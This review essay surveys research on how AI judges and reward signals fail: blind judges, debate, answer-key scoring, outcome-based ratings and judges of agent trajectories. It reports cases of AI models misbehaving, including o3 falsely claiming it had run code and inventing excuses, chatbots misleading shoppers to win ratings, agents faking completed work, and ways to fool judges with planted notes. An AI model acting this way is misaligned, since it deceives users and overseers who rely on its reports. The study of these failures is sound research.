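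The blind judge on IFEval wasn't shown the user's request, but few judges in real use have so little information. More commonly, a judge reads the user's message but not the system prompt, such as an airline customer's question without the airline's refund rules. Kumar and colleagues imitated this in an exploratory run on the 300 responses. A language model rewrote each request to remove every requirement about format, length, capital letters, keywords and structure, and the judge saw the rewritten request with the response.

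When the model revised its response using this judge's reports, the share of requirements met fell by 8 points, compared with 12 for the judge that saw only the response. Two repeats gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4 points. The model fixed 28 requirements but broke 66, and the result was 14 points below what a bare request to revise achieved. Knowing what the user wanted reduced the loss by only about a third, and that improvement is barely distinguishable from zero. Nobody could have guessed most of these requirements from the rest of the request. Hiding a system prompt that asks for accuracy or politeness would probably do less harm, since a judge looks for those qualities anyway.

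The models' parameters stayed fixed, so no training took place. Kumar and colleagues compare the loop to training against a faulty reward model, and in both cases the evaluator's mistakes steer the output. But a policy in training receives scores and no written criticism, so the size of the drop on IFEval is weak evidence of how much damage a reward model with the same blind spot would do.

### How much weight the study can bear

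Kumar and colleagues, who work at a company called Hosho, recorded 83 specific predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp. They tested 81. Only 32 met the target, although the results went in the expected direction for 50. They also made some of the predictions about news summaries after seeing related results.

The study's theory treats a judge as a regulator in the sense used by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, and a score of 32 out of 81 is poor support for it. Most attempts to predict exact quantities from the theory failed. The broad contrasts mostly held, including the gap between blind and informed judges and the harm on IFEval from acting on blind judges' feedback.

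Automatic matching is a bigger problem for some of the numbers. On RAGTruth and the news summaries, the judge writes its complaints in free text, and a small language model usually decides whether each complaint refers to an error that the annotators marked. Giving the judge the source raised the share of RAGTruth errors found from 65% to 91% by this method. A stricter method, which looks for overlap between the judge's quotations and the marked text, gave 95% without the source and 92% with it, but it may reward a judge without the source for quoting nearly everything. No person checked the matches, though a second language model agreed with over 90% of them on RAGTruth.

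The results for the wrong document, the 11% extract and the news summaries all depend on this matching, although for the news summaries the stricter method ranks the human summary and the blind judge in the same order. The comparison of cheap and expensive judges and the revision experiment on IFEval don't depend on it, and they are the best evidence in the study.

### Judges that have the source and still get it wrong

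Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested 20 models as judges and always supplied the source. Their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of answers. A judge should choose between them first by whether each answer is right to refuse or right not to, then by faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, in that order. It compares each pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random choice would score 25%.

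The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. When a model had wrongly refused to answer, as in the house-extension example, o1 chose the proper answer 96% of the time, but when the source didn't contain the answer, it chose the refusal only 48% of the time. On conciseness in question answering, it scored 15%, which is worse than chance and suggests that it consistently favors longer answers. Judges also tended to do worse as the source and the answers got longer.

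For six of the judges, Xu and colleagues asked another model whether each correct verdict rested on the right criterion. When they counted only the verdicts that did, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. o1 is now an old model, and newer ones would presumably do better. Unlike Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the benchmark never removes the source, so it measures only how well judges use the information they are given.

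Context can also change what an evaluator pays attention to. Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, gave evaluators the context missing from vague questions. The evaluators then relied less on surface qualities such as style, and some pairs of models swapped places in the rankings.

### Debaters who read the text for the judge

Debate may help a judge who can't read the source by letting the judge hear from those who have read it. In this method, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's lies. In early tests, short debates between people brought no significant improvement. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but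 the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) showed in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate between AI models can help a judge who can't read the source text. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which had the story, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

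| Help for the judge | AI judge | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

A program marked the debaters' quotations that appeared word for word in the story, and the judge had instructions to trust only those. The AI judge did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote, and much better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. So much of the benefit came from getting relevant passages to the judge, as the three nearest sentences did in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. The arguments gave the debater on the wrong side more room to mislead. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without checked quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

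They also imitated training pressure by generating several arguments at a time and keeping the most persuasive. This made the judge more accurate with two debaters and less accurate with one adviser. This is a point in favour of debate, because ordinary training on a judge's approval is closer to the single-adviser setup.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. In three of them, the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters had. Debate beat answering without the article for every judge except the weakest, but all the judges did best when they read the article themselves. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "information is best used directly, even by a weak model". This favors putting the document in the judge's prompt when a developer can do so.

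In the other six tasks, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. But it helped in one way that matters for training when the adviser chose which answer to defend. A single adviser was about equally convincing to judges whether its answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges rejected more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones.

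*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge that can already see everything. Elasky and colleagues think some of the earlier gains from debate came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. In their tests, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, the judge saw the whole problem and a proposed answer. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

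People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave non-experts questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, but a single adviser didn't help. The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

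Nearly all of these experiments used debate only to improve a verdict and did not train the debaters on that verdict. Carro and colleagues report that this has begun to change, and that debate training has reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They also cite an experiment on mathematical reasoning in which training against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

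## Evaluators who know the answer or the outcome

An AI model answers a factual question and is 30% sure it is right. A program compares the answer with an answer key and awards 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing therefore earns 0.3 points more on average than admitting ignorance. As with the airline agent that couldn't see the fare conditions, training on these scores teaches the model to guess, even though the program never mistakes a wrong answer for a right one.

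Unlike the judges in the previous section, who lacked a document that the policy had, the evaluator here has information that the policy lacked. This may include an answer key, hidden software tests, the true contents of a database, or a record of what happened after a customer took the policy's advice. The evaluator cannot tell from any of these whether the policy had any way of knowing the answer.

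### What a wrong answer should cost

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer loses λ points, a policy that is right with probability q scores q − λ(1 − q) on average by guessing. This beats the 0 points for "I don't know" only if q is above λ/(1 + λ).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing when 30% sure | Guessing pays if confidence is above |
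| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

Most AI benchmarks use the rule in the first row. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is one reason models still state plausible falsehoods, because developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

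Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. It lowered accuracy for all four, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But when one point was deducted for each error, the safeguard raised all four scores. For GPT-5, they report that accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42 and the score with the deduction rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

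Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can decide whether to guess. This gives the model some of the evaluator's information without giving away the answer. The four models didn't use this information well when the penalty was high. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all of them scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

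Hidden tests are an answer key for code. They need to stay hidden because a policy that can read them can write a program that returns the expected outputs and does nothing else. They also reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance. SWE-bench accepts a software fix if it passes a set of tests, so a model that reports it couldn't find the bug scores the same as one that submits a bad fix. Tests can also be unfair. If a test calls a function by a name that the task never mentions, a correct program fails unless the policy guesses the name.

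The same problem arises when the evaluator knows what a user meant. In an example from the 2025 paper, someone asks about phones and gets an answer about mobile phones, but she meant landlines. An evaluator who knows this would mark the answer wrong. The policy didn't have this information, and its best reply may have been to ask her which kind she meant, so the scoring has to give some credit for asking.

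### Without the key, confidence may earn the points

Withholding the answer key from a grader doesn't make it fairer to an unsure policy. Suppose an AI judge can't tell whether an answer is right, and it passes 80% of confident answers and 40% of hedged ones. A policy that is 30% sure of its answer then gets an average reward of 0.8 if it sounds certain and 0.4 if it admits doubt. These rewards would be the same if it were 5% or 95% sure, so the policy also has no incentive to be right.

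These pass rates are invented, but experiments have found this kind of bias in real reward models and AI judges. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models by adding an expression of uncertainty to the start of some answers. A good reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. Every model tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a similar bias in all the AI judges it tested, including GPT-4o.

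An answer key removes this bias if the grader only checks for a match. It is less useful when many answers are acceptable, as with the human-written summaries that misled Kumar and colleagues' judge.

### Penalties that fail in training

The formula for when to guess assumes that the policy makes the best choice. But training adjusts a policy in small steps, and the size of the penalty can have no effect on those steps. GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question, usually subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses abstain, scoring 0, and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstentions get +1 and the wrong answers get −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so they get the same +1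 and −1.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) use this to explain why an earlier attempt to train one model to follow different stated penalties had failed. Most groups contained only one or two different scores, so the size of the penalty rarely mattered. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, which would otherwise make training unstable. A model with 4 billion parameters then responded to the accuracy target in its prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

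Penalizing wrong answers can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error often led models to abstain on every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small model almost never abstained on medical questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, and always abstained when it was 0.3. A second model, less sensitive to the reward, abstained on 41% of questions at 0.3, and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

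*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this collapse can happen. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers the policy's general tendency to answer, including on questions it would get right. Once it rarely answers, training has few answers to reward. The KL term, which should pull the policy back towards the starting model, weakens at the same rate. The average score rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In the paper's experiments, within ten training steps, models stopped answering questions they could still solve.

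Their solution is to train the policy to always answer and report a confidence c. After training, the policy abstains when c is below a threshold the developer chooses. The report earns 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy that is 30% sure earns 0.79 on average by reporting 30%, and only 0.30 by reporting 100%. The evaluator needs the answer key to calculate this score, but the score rewards the policy for revealing its uncertainty. It is unsettled whether confidence reports work better than direct abstention. He and colleagues compared their method with one based on confidence reports. The reports gave the higher overall score with a 4-billion-parameter model but the lower one with a 30-billion-parameter model.

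### Why a critic can safely know more

A critic, which predicts the reward during training, can use the answer key without creating an incentive to guess. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its reward was higher than the critic predicted.

Suppose the airline's agent answers "yes" to half of all refund questions and "I would have to check" to the other half. As before, 70% of the tickets are refundable. A correct "yes" scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and offering to check scores 0.5. A critic given only the question predicts an average score of 0.6. A critic also given the ticket record predicts 0.75 if the ticket is refundable and 0.25 if it isn't.

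| Ticket | Share of cases | "Yes" compared with the uninformed estimate | "Yes" compared with the informed estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refundable | 70% | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Not refundable | 30% | −0.60 | −0.25 |
| Average | | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Both critics push the agent towards "yes" equally hard on average, but the informed one gives a steadier signal. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove a general version of this. Let h be everything the policy has observed, i the extra information, a the action, and Q the expected reward from then on. The direction in which training moves the policy is the average of

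Q(h, i, a) · ∇ log π(a | h),

where π(a | h) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and ∇ gives the change in its parameters that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The second factor doesn't depend on i. Averaging over i therefore turns Q(h, i, a) into Q(h, a), which is what a critic without the extra information would estimate.

Earlier proofs required the critic to receive the complete state of the environment. Ebi and colleagues show that any signal that depends on the state can replace it, even the action an expert would have taken. The critic must still receive the policy's history, because a critic that receives only the state is generally not well defined when the policy has a partial view. The result applies to exact values, but a real critic has to learn its estimates, and extra information doesn't necessarily make them easier to learn.

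The theorem takes the reward as given, so it doesn't establish what the reward should depend on. If offering to check earned 0.8 instead of 0.5, "yes" would on average score 0.05 below expectation with either critic, and training would push the agent towards checking.

### A scorer that doesn't need the reasoning

Sometimes the evaluator should have the answer but not the question. In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) train models to reason about the next word of a text. The policy reads the text and describes which words could plausibly follow. A second language model, which doesn't change during training, reads only this description and predicts the next word. The reward is the probability the second model gives to the actual next word.

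They prove that this reward can fail if the scorer also reads the text. Suppose a passage describes Mary's work in a hospital and ends with "Mary is a", and the next word is "nurse". The policy wrote its reasoning from the passage alone, so the reasoning contains no evidence about the next word that isn't already in the passage. A perfect scorer would therefore give "nurse" the same probability, say 0.6, whether the reasoning was excellent or meaningless. Every response would get the same reward, so training could not reinforce good reasoning over bad.

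A second theorem covers policies that write reasoning and then give an answer, with a reward that depends only on the answer. The training signal has one part for the answer and one for the reasoning. If the policy comes to give the same answers whatever its reasoning contains, the reasoning part drops to zero. Accuracy can keep improving even though the reasoning no longer affects the answer.

Both theorems describe extreme cases. A real scorer is imperfect, and reasoning that works through a difficult step could help it even if it has the text. Shen and colleagues also compared their method with others. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with averages calculated from their scores on ten reasoning benchmarks.

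| Training reward | What the scorer sees | Average on ten benchmarks | Score on ambiguous references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | | 69.7 | 36.1 |
| Correct next word | The policy's answer | 66.4 | 56.4 |
| Improvement in the prediction | Text and reasoning | 69.6 | 15.4 |
| BOW, basic version | Reasoning only | 69.7 | 50.7 |
| BOW, full version | Reasoning, and the text separately | 70.8 | 78.9 |

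Hiding the text from the scorer made almost no difference to general reasoning but a large difference on ambiguous references, where a good answer keeps several meanings open. That gap was much smaller with a Llama model (21.2 against 15.9). The full version lets the scorer read the text in a separate step, and lowers the reward if the prediction from the reasoning differs too much from the prediction from the text. The methods also differ in other ways, so the table only weakly supports the theorem.

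This is consistent with the finding that judges need the source to check an answer, because BOW's scorer instead measures how much useful information the reasoning carries. The true next word keeps the policy from inventing a convenient text. However, the method trains the reasoning directly, which can make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

### Waiting to see how the advice turned out

For advice, the closest thing to an answer key is often the outcome. A shopper who wants an 8K television may be delighted with a chatbot that tells her two models qualify, until she buys one and finds that it isn't 8K. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on ratings given before and after the evaluator learned the outcome.

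They argue that a rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise her expectations by misleading her. If the evaluator instead sees an outcome, real or simulated, the chatbot can't improve its score this way. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold, but it must not base its predictions on what the chatbot told the user, because the chatbot could then mislead the simulator too.

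The experiments simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, the chatbot had a table with the price and eight features of each of three products. The user couldn't see the table and had to ask. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. Each task had 10,000 such comparisons for training.

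Liang and colleagues measured the user's true utility separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. The score for a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. This scoring has the same form as a test that penalizes wrong answers. When the evaluator chose without seeing the outcome, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. When it saw the outcome first, both rose.

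They then recruited 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots, all versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and they could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
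| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a company that asked customers only at the end of the chat could not have told which chatbot was misleading them.

The size of the improvement is partly due to the experiment's design. The evaluator learned whether the product was suitable, which is also the main thing the utility measure counts, and suitability is easy to simulate from a short table of features. More surprisingly, after training only on shopping, the chatbot's average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with outcome-based ratings and slipped to 0.43 with immediate ones. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions whose effects unfold in several stages.

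Outcomes can also fail to reveal important mistakes. People who didn't buy anything had no new information when they gave their second rating. If a chatbot had wrongly talked one of them out of a suitable television, she would have had no reason to lower her rating. A simulator with the full product table can reveal that mistake, but a shop's purchase and return records alone can't.

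## Agents judged with and without their steps and tool outputs

A user asked a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model for a large random prime number. The model gave a number and claimed to have generated and tested it with a Python program, although it couldn't run programs in that conversation. When the user objected that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

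Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published these conversations in April 2025 in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. Its researchers talked to the model themselves and also had another AI model question it. They found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed more often than its other models that they had used a code tool.

They offered several explanations but couldn't test them. The model may have hallucinated, or gone along with what the user seemed to expect. Training that rewards only correct answers may have encouraged guessing. The model also loses its chain of thought from earlier turns, so it may have to invent an explanation when a user asks how it got an answer. Working without tools may also have been unfamiliar to o3, since OpenAI's system card describes it as using Python and other tools within its chain of thought.

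Another possible explanation is that the people rating answers in training couldn't tell whether the model had really used a tool, so they may have rewarded convincing claims that it had. This would fit the log-file model, but it is only a hypothesis. Transluce had no access to o3's training, so it couldn't check what the raters saw. Halstead and Westover report that the smaller o3-mini also claimed to have done work it hadn't. They suggest that this might result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules, but they also list other explanations.

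A judge with the record of o3's tool calls could have rejected its claims immediately, because the record would contain no program. But a judge that has the record may not compare it with the reply.

### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, either issues a refund or passes the case to a person, and then replies. A program plants a fault by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the run, so that every tool output comes from the simulated desk. The refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, so a run can break the rules and still end with the right refund.

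The test set had 100 correct runs and 50 runs for each of six faults. Two judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The outcome judge received the request and the final reply. The step judge also received every thought, tool call and tool output, with instructions to check each step against the procedure.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Outcome judge objects | Step judge objects |
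| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 100% |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops early with a holding message | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (correct run) | | 33% | 0% |

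The outcome judge cannot tell improper refunds from correct ones, because the agent's reply is identical in both cases and the judge gives both the same verdict. It objects to three quarters of the improper refunds, but it also objected to 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. The two refund faults occur only where a refund is due, which is where this judge objects most. It objected to none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent passed on an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer case.

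Mohammadi therefore takes the rate at which a judge objects to the faulty versions and subtracts the rate at which it objects to the correct originals. For the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the difference is zero for the outcome judge and 100 percentage points for the step judge. The expected difference on these faults is zero for any judge that sees only the request and the reply, however capable it is. If such a judge scored a policy in training, a refund issued without an eligibility check would earn the same reward on average as one issued with a check.

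The outcome judge also objected to a third of the correct runs, even though its instructions said that not seeing the steps was no evidence of a failure. If 5% of real runs were faulty, only 9% of its objections would be justified. The step judge raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, and with the same 5% of runs faulty, 55% of its objections would be justified.

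The step judge did worst on the fault that most resembles o3's behaviour. It passed 41 of the 50 replies containing an invented promise. It caught an invented voucher in all eight runs that included one, but caught the other three invented sentences in only one of 42 runs. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, which no tool output mentioned. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the false claim in its explanation and accepted it.

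### The view and the instructions

The two judges differed in both their instructions and the information they were given. Mohammadi published predictions, then ran all four combinations of instructions and information to separate their effects. The last three columns give the objection rate for faulty runs minus the rate for their correct originals, in percentage points.

| What the judge saw | Its task | Objections to correct runs | Four faults that don't change the reply | Early stop | Invented promise |
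| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0 | 78 | 14 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −1 | 80 | 18 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 69 | 94 | 26 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 100 | 88 | 18 |

The judge needed to see the steps to detect the four hidden faults. When it saw all the steps but was asked to judge only the reply, it still caught every refund of the wrong amount and every refund without an eligibility check. It caught 32 of the 50 invented product codes and only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups, so the instruction to check each step mattered mainly for those two faults. Neither showing the judge the steps nor telling it to check each one made it reliable at spotting invented promises.

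This second round also showed that a raw detection rate can mean little. It used the same model and wording as the first round, but a newer version of the software that runs the model. The outcome judge's objection rate on the four hidden faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, though the judge had detected nothing in either round.

Tests with planted faults probably overstate how well the step judge catches faults that agents make on their own. Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 cases as the agent. A rule-checking program found fault with 13 runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step judge flagged only 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round. The seven it missed ended with a reply that read as though the case was settled. The outcome judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the program passed,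 while the step judge flagged 4 of those 47. The program can't detect invented promises, so some of the 47 may have contained real faults.

These rates come from one small model on one simulated desk, and a stronger judge would presumably catch more invented promises. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it had a 99% detection rate but could not tell good runs from bad.

### Judges that inspect the result themselves

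A complete record of an agent's steps can still lack the fact needed to judge its work. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the record may not include the contents of files, database records or live web pages. An agent acting as a judge can use tools to check these directly. The survey compares several such judges on existing benchmarks and finds uneven gains.

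*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests these judges on 155 tasks and 516 trajectories. The tasks fall into three groups, which are web research, files and databases, and office programs such as Word and Excel. For the last two groups, the benchmark replays the agent's actions to restore the computer to the state the agent left it in, and the judge can then query the database or open the document. For web research, the judge can visit the pages the agent cited. In one example, an agent listed films released on the same day in China and the United States, and the judge checked the dates on a box-office site.

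Giving the judge tools raised its F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. F1 combines the share of successful runs that the judge passes with the share of its passes that are correct. The judges without tools could already read the agent's trajectory, so the gain measures what inspection with tools adds to that record. GPT-5 mini had both the largest gain, 31 points on PowerPoint tasks, and the smallest, 2 points on database tasks.

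Shi and colleagues conclude that judges with tools consistently beat even the best judges without them, but their results contain exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, above GPT-5 mini with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it received tools. GPT-5 mini lost about 10 points on broad web searches under a different framework that made it write out its reasoning before each action.

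For training, it also matters which mistakes the tools removed. DeepSeek's results changed like this:

| Task | False positive rate, without and with tools | Successful work it failed, without and with tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-depth web research | 21%, 36% | 49%, 17% |
| Files | 50%, 49% | 30%, 9% |
| Databases | 70%, 57% | 11%, 6% |
| PowerPoint | 11%, 11% | 54%, 21% |
| Excel | 33%, 19% | 28%, 21% |

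On several tasks, most of the improvement came from accepting good work the judge had previously rejected. The judge still passed about half of the failed runs on file tasks and passed more bad web research than before. A policy in training could exploit these mistaken passes. GPT-5 mini's false positive rate fell on most tasks, including from 37% to 9% on Excel, so the pattern depends on the model. The office results come from only 24 to 42 trajectories per program.

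The ablations suggest that gathering evidence and using it well are different skills. Raising the turn limit improved DeepSeek's score on every task tested, especially when the limit was low. More reasoning helped less predictably. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, while DeepSeek did about equally well with and without its reasoning mode. For office tasks, the judge could use a text description of the screen, screenshots, or both. Screenshots alone worked best for Word, and using both worked best for Excel.

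Most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading what a tool returned or reasoning badly about correct evidence, and it seldom failed because it called the wrong tool. In one run, an agent had to move all files with duplicate contents into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found all seven pairs of duplicates and correctly identified the rule the agent had broken, but it still passed the run because it considered the agent's interpretation "defensible".

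### A false note from an expert

An agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. A judge with access to the database counted the new rows, checked several records and passed the run. The researchers then added a false note to the judge's instructions, saying a domain expert had verified that the agent did not succeed. The judge ran the same checks, found the same 200 rows and failed the run. It acknowledged that the evidence pointed to success but wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

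Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, repeated this kind of test with four judges on five datasets, three of them from *AJ-Bench*. Each judge assessed a run three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the run three more times with an expert's note that contradicted that verdict but contained no evidence about the work. The share of initially correct verdicts that changed ranged from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on software fixes to 77% for Qwen3-235B on databases, though the 77% is based on only 47 runs, of which 36 changed.

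| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if notes contradict only its correct verdicts | Accuracy if notes contradict all its verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

The third column is a worst case, because whoever wrote the notes would have to know which verdicts were right. The last column also counts the wrong verdicts that a note corrected. Opus was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate in the worst case, so choosing a judge by ordinary accuracy would have been a mistake here. Sonnet's lead is less certain than it looks, since Sonnet also produced the trajectories in two of the five datasets and may favour its own work.

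To find out why verdicts changed, Brown and colleagues had three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare each judge's investigations with and without the note. In between two thirds and three quarters of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it, as in the database example. The two open models more often invented a reason or stopped investigating too soon. The Claude judges were also more likely to be swayed by the note on runs where they had taken more turns. The extra investigation may not be the cause, because difficult runs may both take more turns and leave more room for doubt.

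The wording of the note made a large difference. In a separate test, Sonnet looked for types of error in failed runs. It reported many more of the errors named in the note when it was told they were present than when it was asked to check for them. Attributing the claim to an expert had about twice the effect of attributing it to an earlier AI judge. In the main pass-or-fail test, a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run still overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

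When Sonnet was the judge, telling it that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut the share of correct verdicts that a note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected from 30% to 12%. Across the four judges, about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. In one case, a web page that would have disproved an agent's claim was blocked, and without a note the judge assumed the claim was true. With a note stating that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page and correctly failed the run.

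For a training pipeline, leaving unsupported verdicts out of the judge's instructions seems safer than relying on the judge to disregard them. If an earlier reviewer noticed something specific, the instructions can include it as something to check and leave out the reviewer's conclusion.

### What a tool output can establish

A trajectory contains both text the agent wrote and outputs from the tools it used. When an agent queries a database, the software running the agent records the query and the reply. The agent then writes an account of the result, such as "all 200 records are in place". The recorded reply is better evidence than the agent's account, just as a test log is better evidence than a coding agent's claim that all tests pass.

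A judge can only use this difference if it can tell which text came from tools and which came from the agent. The developer should take tool outputs from the system's own log and mark where each one begins and ends. An output that the agent has copied into its final message counts as the agent's text, even if it looks like a log, and so does a remark in its reasoning that a test passed. This matters because judges respond to text that appears to come from the agent. When Brown and colleagues moved their false claim about errors from the system prompt to a message apparently written by the agent, the claim still had a little over half its original effect. A later experiment in which researchers rewrote only the agents' reasoning shows the same weakness more directly.

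Genuine tool outputs can also mislead a judge. In Brown and colleagues' tests, one agent had to analyse a database with about 300,000 employees, but it created its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those instead. Every output in its log was real, and its results were well formed. When the judge had a note stating that the work was complete, it looked only at the agent's tables and scored the work 95 out of 100. Without the note, it counted the rows in the original tables and scored the work 25. A judge therefore needs to know which data the agent could have created or altered, and be able to inspect the data the agent should have used.

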